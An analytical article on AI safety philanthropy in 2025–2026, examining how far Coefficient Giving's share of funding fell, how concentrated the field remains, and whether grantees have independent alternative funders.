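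More grantmakers will not help much if there are too few capable teams to fund. Founders are scarce, and a research group usually cannot double its staff every year without lowering its standards. If Anthropic's shareholders gave billions of dollars within a year or two, the shortage of teams would probably become a problem even with several hundred grantmakers.

Money for small projects, however, was still scarce in 2026. A new initiative called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for its $1 million in grants and funded 33 projects, according to Manifund. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from it. Funding those 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million.

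## Whether the largest funder's share of the money fell

Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic money for AI safety has probably fallen, but nobody can say by how much until a handful of other funders publish their grants. Coefficient (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) supplied about 72% of the money in 2025, and will supply about 54% in 2026 if every funder gives what observers expected in November. Its own giving has grown very fast, so the new funders of 2026 will lower its share only if their giving grows faster.

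### Coefficient Giving's growth in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 Coefficient published a request for proposals for technical safety research. It offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, and more if the applications were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that more capable models had by then made safety experiments easier, so the field was short of money and people rather than promising ideas. The request helped to more than triple Coefficient's technical safety giving in a year, and Coefficient made over 200 grants in 2025.

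The table compares these technical grants with the broader totals in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The amounts in the second row include those in the first.

| Coefficient's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | no total yet |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
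| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to the work in the second row, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. In March, it had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money later. By May, Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. Coefficient's own forecast changed that much in two months, which is a reason to treat outsiders' forecasts for other funders with some caution.

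Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the hurry. Its staff now think AI able to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and want organisations to hire and make plans before the new money arrives.

Coefficient's grants became larger and quicker. Its global catastrophic risks division, which covers AI and biosecurity, has made most of its grants of over $20 million in 2026. A typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

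The largest grant was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The full $160 million is more than four times the total funding of the Alignment Project, which supported 60 projects.

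Timaeus started with $143,000 from people who recommend grants on the Manifund platform, according to Manifund (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it in 2025. Timaeus has now merged into Resolution, whose only funder to start with is Coefficient. Resolution hopes to raise money elsewhere once it has results.

Redwood Research, known for its work on controlling AI systems that may not be trustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood had already received $36 million in November 2025. Epoch AI received a three-year renewal of $68 million, more than double what Coefficient had given it over the previous four years.

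Coefficient plans to keep growing. In September 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 for the earliest stage to $200 million or more for the latest. It also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient and Good Ventures by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither has a financial interest in companies that Coefficient's policy grants might affect. These investments may reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. It is unclear whether the $1 billion for 2026 includes any of them.

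### The share in 2025 and 2026

The table in Manifund's November 2026 bulletin, which covers Coefficient and twelve other funders, is the best single source for comparing them. Adding up its rows gives the following totals.

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| Twelve other funders | $157 million | $852 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |
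| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

Coefficient's giving would grow to 2.4 times its 2025 level, and the other funders' giving to 5.4 times. Coefficient would still give four times as much as the next funder, the OpenAI Foundation. In 2025 it gave almost seven times as much as the next funder, Longview Philanthropy.

The largest funder's share doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided. Economists measure how concentrated a whole market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the percentage shares. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. A field with one funder would score 100², or 10,000, and a field with two equal funders would score 50² + 50², or 5,000.

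In 2025, the total was about 5,400 points, with about 5,218 from Coefficient's 72.2% share, 112 from Longview's 10.6%, and 78 from the other funders. For 2026, the total is about 3,300 points, with about 2,916 from Coefficient's 54.0% share, 182 from the OpenAI Foundation's 13.5%, 117 from Longview's 10.8%, and 83 from the other funders.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same score. That number rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026, so the field would be much less concentrated than before, though still concentrated.

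### How much the result depends on estimates

Most of the figures in the 2026 column are expectations, and some rows overlap or leave money out. The next table shows how Coefficient's share changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption about 2026 | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|
| Manifund's figures are right | 54% |
| The OpenAI Foundation gives nothing | 62% |
| Moskovitz's gifts through other funds count as Coefficient's | 56% |
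| No money appears twice | 54% |
| Government and company-backed funds count too | 51% |
| Coefficient's $1 billion includes $150 million for biosecurity | 50% |
| Coefficient's three largest known grants count year by year | 49% |
| Several other funders give no more than they did in 2025 | 76% |

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the most doubtful large figure because it is based on unpublished grants. Without it, the total falls to $1,602 million and the concentration index is about 4,200. But the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of these grants in June, so leaving out the full $250 million probably understates its funding.

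Manifund's table lists two sums from Dustin Moskovitz under other funders: $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and the roughly $5 million he planned for Lightcone Commons. Adding both to Coefficient's giving raises its share by only two percentage points. With both sums included, the share would be 65% if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing.

The table counts some money twice. BlueDot Impact's expected $11 million is probably in large part Coefficient's money, about $2 million of the Lightcone Commons round came from the Long-Term Future Fund, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made about $3 million of its grants through Manifund. Removing all $16 million changes Coefficient's share by less than half a percentage point. Some overlaps may be larger, because donors advised by Longview could also give through other funds in the table.

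The table omits governments and most company-backed funds. For 2026, the main additions would be about $36 million from the Alignment Project, $21 million from ARIA's Safeguarded AI, $7 million from Canada's institute and $5 million from Mercor. Nvidia's promised computing would add $50 million, though the company made its offer only in October. The total of $119 million is too high, because it counts some of ARIA's spending twice and treats computing as cash. The American programme AI Forge has not published a total, but ten awards of $1.5 million would lower Coefficient's share by less than a further half a percentage point.

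For a fair comparison, the 2025 total needs similar additions. Adding about $33 million from ARIA, Canada and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund lowers Coefficient's share that year from 72% to 68%. Including governments and companies therefore lowers Coefficient's share in both years but hardly changes how much it fell.

Coefficient's own figure for 2026 is also uncertain. A Coefficient Giving job notice puts AI and biosecurity together at "around $1 billion". If the notice is right, subtracting the $150 million Coefficient had already given to biosecurity by September leaves $850 million for AI. But the September announcement put the figure at "over" a billion before adding biosecurity. Each extra $100 million would raise Coefficient's share by about two points.

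Some of that billion is for later years. Counting only one year of Redwood's grant and one year of Epoch's would remove about $80 million. Resolution has not said how long its $160 million should last, but spreading it over three years would remove another $107 million and leave Coefficient with 49%. Counting 2025 grants the same way would also lower Coefficient's figure for that year, which included multi-year grants such as $25.6 million to BlueDot over three years.

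The last row of the table is the most serious challenge to the result. Coefficient's share stays at 72% if the other funders give $384 million in 2026, less than half of what Manifund expects. They could give less. In one scenario, the OpenAI Foundation and the GTR AI Safety Fund give nothing, while Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences repeat their 2025 giving. Astralis gives only the $60 million it had raised by August, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives the $25 million in Manifund's grant database. If everyone else gives the expected amount, the twelve would give $317 million, and Coefficient's share would rise to 76%.

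These funders are unlikely to all fall short at once. Longview says 2026 will be substantially bigger than 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million would bring Coefficient's share back down to 69%. Still, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $560 million of the $695 million increase expected from the other funders. Funders have missed such plans before. Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund says this seems not to have happened.

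Comparing Coefficient's published grants with other funders' plans would understate Coefficient's share. By mid-October, its public database showed $287 million for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts, but did not include the grants to Resolution or Tsimerman, or the latest one to Redwood. Adding the other funders' expected $852 million to that figure would put Coefficient's share of the total at only 25%.

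The 2025 share is more certain but not exact. Manifund reached $409 million by adding Coefficient's AI fund ($324 million) to a second fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks ($85 million). The second figure fell from $97 million to $85 million in the two weeks to 1 October, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million gives a share of 69%. The $351 million covers technical safety, security and field-building, the same work as the $1 billion forecast, so a fall from 69% to 54% is the more consistent comparison.

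The other funders' total for 2025 is also too low, because Manifund had no figures for Astralis or the GTR fund. Astralis gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months, or about $20 million a year. Adding $20 million to the 2025 total lowers Coefficient's share from 72% to 70%, so a small part of the apparent fall comes from missing data.

### The share of technical research

All these totals include policy, training and other work as well as technical research. Even a single funder's grants don't divide clearly into categories. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations, puts about 86% of the round under AI and 7% under biosecurity.

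Coefficient gave $157 million to technical research alone in 2025, which happens to equal the other twelve funders' total for all their AI safety work. About $45 million in technical funding that year can be traced to other outside funders: $10 million from Schmidt Sciences, $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, up to $9 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and roughly $21 million from ARIA. Coefficient supplied 78% of the combined total from these five funders.

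That share is too high, because Longview, Macroscopic, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave another $112 million without publishing how much was for technical research. Coefficient's share was 66% if a third of that money was for technical research, and 50% if all of it was, which is very unlikely. Coefficient therefore supplied at least half of the known outside money for technical research in 2025, and probably about two-thirds.

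Coefficient has not published its total spending on technical research for 2026, but its grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman alone total $240 million. In 2025, technical research made up 45% of its spending on technical safety, security and field-building. The same share of $1 billion would be about $447 million.

The other funders would give roughly $350 million to technical work. About $94 million of this would come from the Alignment Project, ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, assuming the last gives the same proportion to technical work as before. The other $256 million is a third of the $768 million that Manifund's remaining funders expect to give. Coefficient's share of technical funding would then fall from 66% to 56%, or to 63% without the OpenAI Foundation.

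The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that a third of the other funders' money goes to technical safety research. Macroscopic and Astralis appear to give most of their money to other work, so a third may be too high for them. The OpenAI Foundation may give a quarter or less of its AI resilience money to model safety. If the true proportion is below a third, Coefficient's share of technical funding is higher than estimated and has fallen less.

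*Announcing Trace* introduced a database that could eventually replace some of this guesswork. Manifund started Trace in August 2026 to combine grant lists, tax filings and recipients' disclosures. By November it listed more than 4,900 AI safety grants totaling $3.5 billion, some dating back to 2007. Anyone can download the records and total them by year, funder or type of work.

These totals are uncertain, however. Manifund (2026) warns that AI did most of the labelling by cause and may have made mistakes, and that the database includes its "best guesses" for funders that do not report their donations. Labelling a lump-sum estimate, such as the one for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, cannot show how much of it paid for technical research. Mislabelling one grant as large as Resolution's would change Coefficient's technical share by several percentage points.

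Trace also changes quickly. At launch it listed more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion. By November their total value had grown by a quarter, but the number of grants had grown by only about 9%. New grants may explain some of the increase, but older records and revised estimates could also contribute. Trace is therefore more useful for finding out who funded a particular organisation than for detecting a change of a few percentage points in one funder's share.

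### Whether the share rose before it fell

Coefficient's share was probably lower before 2025. Only two other philanthropic funders have usable figures for every year from 2023 to 2026: the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), counted together with its successor.

| Year | Coefficient | SFF | LTFF and successor | Coefficient's share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
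| 2023 | $46 million | $33 million | $4.3 million | 55% |
| 2024 | $168 million | $41 million | $5.4 million | 78% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $35 million | $1.2 million | 91% |
| 2026 (expected) | $1,000 million | $64 million | $4 million | 94% |

Coefficient's share of the money from these three funders has grown every year, so the expected fall in its overall share is due entirely to funders outside this group. Almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 money also came from Moskovitz. If the OpenAI Foundation and the other large newcomers reduced their giving, the field would depend on Coefficient more than it did in 2023.

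The jump between 2023 and 2024 may not be real. The 2023 figure for Coefficient is Stephen McAleese's count from its public grant database, while the later figures are Coefficient's own. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, or 57% of the $111.2 million from all sources, including government and company programmes. Coefficient's own figure for that year is 2.6 times as large, partly because the public database is incomplete and partly because the two counts cover different kinds of work. If the 2023 count was too low by the same factor, Coefficient gave about $120 million that year, and its share of the three was already 76%.

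The rise from 2024 to 2025 is better established, because Coefficient's figures for both years come from the same announcement. Coefficient doubled its giving while the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave less. Longview also grew quickly, from under $30 million to more than $60 million, but Coefficient's share still rises from about 69% to 78% when Longview is included.

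The 2024 totals for the other funders in the 2025 table are mostly unknown. If all of them except Longview and the two older funds gave nothing in 2024, Coefficient's share was 69% in both years. If they gave anything, its share was lower in 2024 and rose in 2025. So the field's dependence on its largest funder did not fall between 2024 and 2025, and probably increased, while new institutions were starting programmes.

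### Donors behind the funders

A funder's share of giving includes all the money it directs, which may come from several donors. Coefficient directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the year before and about a fifth of its giving to all causes. If new donors give through Coefficient, its share could rise even as the field depends less on Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

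Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that public share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, mostly for causes other than AI safety. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean about $37 billion in annual giving. Smith expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the money. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith he had "basically no idea" how large his organisation would become.

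The concentration index also counts each funder as a separate source of money, though several could lose their wealth at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI companies. Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz and Tallinn's planned gifts through Lightcone Commons account for about 72% of the money expected in 2026.

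Chen asked people in the field how likely the value or revenue of leading AI companies was to fall drastically, for example by 80%, within two years. One respondent relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Anthropic had gone public by the time Chen published the answers in late November, so its employees could sell shares and diversify once any restrictions on sales ended. Until they and the other donors diversify, a crash in AI shares could cut the budgets of the largest funder and its main alternatives in the same year.

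## Whether funders decided independently and recipients gained a choice

A research group depends less on Coefficient Giving only if another funder would pay for its work when Coefficient won't. Coefficient's share of the field's funding is a poor measure of this, because a second fund that takes advice from the same people as Coefficient will tend to reject the same applicants, and one that spends the same donor's money may run short at the same time.

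However, the source of a fund's money doesn't always determine how its grants are chosen. Between 2024 and 2026, there were cases of funds with different donors sharing an adviser, and of one donor giving through two funds that made quite different choices.

### Who stood behind several funds

| Donor | Funds and calls it supported |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI Safety Fund, Lightcone Commons |
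| Dustin Moskovitz | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons |
| Schmidt Sciences | its own calls, AI Safety Fund, Alignment Project, 2026 call on multi-agent safety |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | AI Safety Fund, Alignment Project |
| Google, Google DeepMind and Google.org | AI Safety Fund, 2026 call on multi-agent safety |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI, Alignment Project, 2026 call on multi-agent safety |

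Five of these have more than one donor: the AI Safety Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call. Tallinn or Schmidt Sciences supported all five. This overlap matters less where someone else chose the grants, as AISI did for the Alignment Project.

Funders were also connected through their advisers. Manifund lists five people on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, including Ajeya Cotra, JueYan Zhang and Percy Liang. Cotra, formerly a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, now works at METR, which Schmidt Sciences has funded. Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also contributed to the Alignment Project. Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, built the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench with Coefficient's support. There is no public evidence that any of them influenced a grant in which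 they had an interest, or of how much weight the foundation gives their advice.

Coefficient's advice to donors probably matters more. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its staff advised over 20 individual donors who were giving significant amounts to AI safety. Anyone planning to give at least $250,000 a year can ask for a custom portfolio of recommended grants. A donor who follows this portfolio is a new source of money, but Coefficient's staff still picked the candidate grants. Coefficient also refers donors to Longview Philanthropy and Zhang's fund, which it describes as independent.

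Staff moved between funders and recipients as well. The founders of Resolution include Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist, and members of the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, a government-led fund with 15 partners. Resolution has one donor, Coefficient. It plans to pass a small part of its grant on to outside researchers, so some of them will receive Coefficient's money from what looks like a new funder.

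### One donor, two sets of choices

Good Ventures stopped supporting organisations tied to the rationalist community in 2024. Two years later, Moskovitz provided $3 million to one such organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's 2026 grant list shows his contributions separately from Tallinn's. Tallinn's figures in the table include matching pledges.

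| Recipient, 2026 | Tallinn | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $671,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Dovetail | $19,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $65,000 | $435,000 |
| FAR.AI | $104,000 | $771,000 |
| Epoch AI | $104,000 | $542,000 |
| Apollo Research | $9,000 | $306,000 |
| Timaeus | $685,000 | $144,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $492,000 | none |
| METR | $2,201,000 | none |

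Dovetail and the Eisenstat Research Program work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, reason and act. Benjamin Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that Open Philanthropy had judged most such work below its funding bar. Yet Moskovitz gave these two groups $1.4 million through the S-process. This is good evidence that a different selection method can change what gets funded even when the money comes from the same person. It is not conclusive, because the fund doesn't explain how it divided each grant between the two donors, and Moskovitz may have changed his mind since 2024.

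The new arrangement did less to widen support for FAR.AI, Epoch AI and Apollo Research. All three had already received grants from Coefficient, whose main donor is Moskovitz. In 2026 he also supplied 88% of the money FAR.AI received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 84% of Epoch's and 97% of Apollo's.

### Whether recipients could lose their largest donor

Jack Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes testing whether a field is too concentrated by asking whether another funder could supply most of a group's budget if its main funder withdrew. Lewars acknowledges that he would benefit from a field with more funders, since he advises donors and manages a small fund. His test is still more useful than a count of donors.

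Epoch AI is the easiest to test because it publishes the amount and date of nearly every large donation. The donations listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding* add up to $50.1 million since 2022, of which Coefficient supplied $47.8 million, or 96%.

Epoch listed three donors from 2022 to 2024 and eight in 2025 and 2026, but Coefficient's share of the listed donations fell only from 98.7% to 94.5%. Coefficient's latest payment, $22.7 million in October 2026, is evidently one year of its three-year, $68 million renewal. To replace that payment, Epoch would need about twenty times what its other listed donors give in a year. Epoch also earns money from contracts with companies and governments but doesn't publish the amounts. This income would have to be very large for Epoch to keep its present size without Coefficient.

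FAR.AI's finances are harder to assess because its funding announcement does not give the amount each funder promised. The announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), covers commitments obtained during 2025 and lists five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

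The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, most of it as a matching pledge. The AI Safety Fund's calls capped grants at $600,000, so these two funders supplied at most about $1.5 million, or 5% of FAR.AI's roughly $30 million. The remaining $28.5 million came from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, CSET and any supporters FAR.AI did not list. Schmidt Sciences spent only about $10 million in total on its first 27 projects, so Coefficient probably supplied more than half of FAR.AI's money. CSET has itself received grants from Coefficient, so its contribution may not have been fully independent of Coefficient.

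FAR.AI described its supporters as diverse and said that diversified funding would help it "weather funding environment changes". If Coefficient supplied 80% of its funding, a share that Todd called common, the other donors' $6 million would pay for FAR.AI's original 15 researchers for about 16 months, by McAleese's rule of thumb. In that case, FAR.AI could probably survive the loss of Coefficient for a while, but it would have to abandon much of its planned growth to more than 30 researchers.

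METR is in a stronger position. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's list of donors now also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Astralis, AISI, Longview's pooled funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Coefficient.

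Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a directory entry with an AI-written summary, gives METR's 2025 revenue as $13.6 million and its operating budget as $8.2 million, with no single source supplying as much as half the revenue. If these figures are right, METR would have kept at least $6.8 million without its largest donor, enough to cover 83% of its budget. The summary may contain mistakes, but the long donor list also suggests that METR would pass Lewars's test.

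METR turned down money to gain some of this independence. Barnes once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's newly rich staff. It does accept free use of the companies' models, and a supplier of those would be harder to replace than a donor.

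Apollo Research began with $1.54 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2023 (Good Ventures' *Apollo Research*) and later received another $2.18 million (Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*). It has since received money from the AI Safety Fund and the foundation behind the GTR fund, but its largest donor's current share of its funding is not public.

Sales to customers may be Apollo's best protection if it loses a grant. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and setting up a separate team to sell safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. It cited growing demand for its research and tests. But customers will mostly pay for what they need, and some of Apollo's research on deceptive models may have no buyer.

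LawZero started with $30 million from several large donors, including Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Zeff (2025) in *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab*. LawZero reported that a later grant from the Gates Foundation, which is not a traditional AI safety funder, brought the total to over $35 million. Neither account lists how much each donor gave at launch. Even if one donor had supplied half the launch money, the other $15 million would pay for 25 researchers for two years by McAleese's rule. After that, LawZero's survival would depend on whether its donors gave again.

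Reserves can matter as much as the number of donors. Redwood Research's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for more than two years at that rate. One year's revenue can be a poor measure of funding when grants cover several years. Redwood got through the gap but did not gain an alternative to its main donor, Coefficient, which later gave it $36.6 million, more than twelve times its 2024 spending (TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*).

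### What the newer funders paid for that Coefficient had not

Funders rarely publish the names of applicants they reject, so it is hard to establish whether new funders paid for work that would otherwise have gone unfunded. The clearest evidence comes from Coefficient Giving, which admitted in 2025 that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable models made technical safety research more worthwhile. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for such research. That fund has published few of its grants, so outsiders cannot tell which projects benefited.

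Agent foundations is the best-documented subject. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program alone, a few months after Todd reported that Open Philanthropy would not fund most work of this kind. Todd was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, but nobody corrected him in the comments on his post. He also reported that the Center for AI Safety was not receiving money from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had just given the center $1.1 million for both research and advocacy.

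METR is a less certain case. Todd noted in 2024 that it had not received money from Open Philanthropy recently, and the Audacious Project's $17 million arrived that year. But METR may not have asked Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, for more, so the lack of recent funding doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had turned it down.

A grant can also be additional because it comes early. Timaeus received its first grant, through Manifund, in August 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient followed with grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) quotes Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, as saying that the first grant let the group start months sooner.

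Manifund goes further and calculates a 53-fold return. It credits Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023. This measures what Coefficient later paid rather than what the research achieved. If small funders judged themselves this way, they would do best by predicting what Coefficient will fund, which would defeat much of the purpose of having separate funders.

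Funders can also leave gaps by avoiding projects they expect others to support. A commenter on Manifund's post recalled that evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund had said they were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient to pay for it. This makes the smaller fund's money more likely to go to projects that would otherwise go unfunded, but a project that everyone expects Coefficient to support can end up with nothing if Coefficient declines. Manifund describes a similar standoff, which it calls "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay.

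For economists and mathematicians new to the field, whether a grant led to research that would not otherwise have happened must mostly be inferred. The Alignment Project supported the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, and there is no public sign that they had ever applied to Coefficient. Both are established professors who could have continued their research without the grant, so it probably affected what they studied more than whether they could work.

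The Topos Institute, a mathematics institute, similarly lists Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA in *Supporters*, but not Open Philanthropy. Topos may never have applied to Open Philanthropy. Its other supporters include the NSF, DARPA and the oil company Chevron, so it has funding options that most specialist safety groups lack.

Coefficient's claims to donors also suggest that good projects went unfunded. It says it can typically point other donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Some of these opportunities exist because Good Ventures won't fund certain groups, and others because a policy organisation wants donors from its own country or political side. Coefficient made the estimate without outside checks and used it to appeal for money, so the multiple is less certain than the existence of the gaps.

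### Shared vetting and shared mistakes

When funders overlap, several can rely on one careful review, which helps while grantmakers are scarce. Co-funding also limits how much a recipient loses when one donor leaves.

How well having several donors protects a recipient depends on how much each one gives. Suppose each of five donors has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. If they give equal amounts, the recipient loses most of its budget only if three or more leave, and the chance of that is less than 1%. If one donor gives 80% of the budget, the chance of losing most of it is 10%, however many small donors there are. Equal shares also protect a recipient less if the donors' wealth all depends on AI companies, because the donors are then more likely to leave at the same time.

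Coefficient Giving reports that many of its leading grantees want to get only a minority of their funding from any single source. If a group accepts at most half its budget from Coefficient, each dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Coefficient. This gives smaller donors more influence than their gifts alone would. A group at its limit also loses two dollars when another donor withdraws one, unless it relaxes its rule.

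Shared judgement among funders is harder to defend than shared money, but complete independence also has a drawback. Suppose three funders each wrongly reject a good project 40% of the time and wrongly support a harmful one 5% of the time. The table shows the results of different ways of making these decisions.

| How the three funders decide | Good project gets nothing | Harmful project gets money |
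|---|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 6% | 14% |
| All follow the first funder half the time | 23% | 10% |
| All always follow the first funder | 40% | 5% |

Far more good projects get funded when funders decide independently, but a harmful project also gets three chances to find a supporter. Lewars calls this problem a form of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several people who can act alone decides the outcome for everyone. He accepts that it is serious in AI safety, and proposes having a small number of large, professional funders, probably fewer than fifteen, who compare notes.

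It helps when funders share facts, such as a warning that an experiment could produce dangerous biological data, but sharing verdicts on proposals moves them towards the bottom row of the table. New funders that hire from the same small pool of grantmakers may end up there without sharing anything, as Lewars also concedes. He suggests hiring from outside the field, for example from the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs, though few of them could assess an interpretability proposal without technical help.

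Zhang's fund is the best example of the value of deciding independently. If it had waited for Open Philanthropy's opinion of technical research in 2024, it would have repeated the delay that Coefficient later regretted. The two largest funders of 2026, Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation, may be less independent of each other. Berger says they compare notes, according to TNW. The Foundation has not published the safety grants that would show how often they agree.
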